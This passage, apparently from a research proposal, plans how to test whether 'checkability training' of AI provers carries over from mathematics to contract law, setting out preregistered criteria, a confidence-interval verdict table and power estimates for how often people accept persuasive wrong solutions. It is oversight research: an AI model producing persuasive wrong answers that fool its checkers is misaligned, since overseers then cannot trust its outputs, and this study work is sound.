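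The experimenters could also give another prover checkability training on contract law itself, making an exception to the rule against using the answer key. Many subjects have no answer key to practise with, so it matters whether the skill carries over from mathematics. But supporters of checkability training could fairly object that a prover with no legal practice was bound to do badly, and that a little practice would fix it. The extra prover would test this. If people can accurately judge its solutions but not those of the mathematics-trained prover, checkable legal writing is possible but the skill did not carry over. If they judge both badly, the fault may lie with the training method, the subject or the checkers, and the result is not evidence against carry-over in particular.

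### Which results would count as transfer

The experimenters should write down their criteria before they collect any data, because patterns chosen afterwards often fail to hold. Wang compared eight possible early signs of how deeply a judge would be fooled. The chosen sign had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, against 0.76 for a plain measure of how well the judge ranked right answers above wrong ones. That advantage disappeared on three new judges, which the plain measure put in the right order and the chosen sign did not. Three judges are too few to say which is better.

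A reasonable main outcome is how much less often people accept persuasive wrong solutions on contract law than they do with the best control that shows reasoning. A fall should count only if d′, which measures how well people tell right solutions from wrong ones, also rises, since people could accept fewer wrong solutions by rejecting everything. If the experimenters decide that a fall of less than 5 points would not be worth the cost of training, they can judge the result by comparing the 95% confidence interval for the fall with that threshold.

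| Where the interval lies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0, reaching 5 points or more | Transfer |
| Entirely above 0, but below 5 points | Partial transfer |
| Includes 0 or lies below it, and stays under 5 points | No transfer |
| Includes both 0 and 5 points | Undecided |

With the equivalent of 1,090 independent judgements of wrong solutions per condition, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. The study will report transfer about four times in five if the true fall is 5 points, and no transfer about as often if there is no true effect. The 5-point threshold is subjective, and a hospital might care about a fall of 1 point, but halving the threshold would quadruple the number of judgements needed.

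The last row is meant to prevent a common mistake, which is to treat the lack of a detected difference as good evidence of transfer when the study could not have detected one. After some of their debates, Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim instead of the one debated. Accuracy was 58.4% on the related claims and 57.6% on the debated ones, which they take as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so the benefit could have been much smaller on the related claims.

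Some mixed results should also count as partial transfer. People might catch more ordinary mistakes but no more of the persuasive ones, which would help only users of a well-meaning model. The benefit might extend to harder mathematics but not to law, which would suggest that the prover had learned how to set out a calculation. The models from other families might judge the legal solutions better while people did not. In that case, the skill would have carried over to a new task but not to human checkers. If false acceptance clearly rises, the experimenters should report harm, even if people reject fewer correct solutions and rate the explanations higher.
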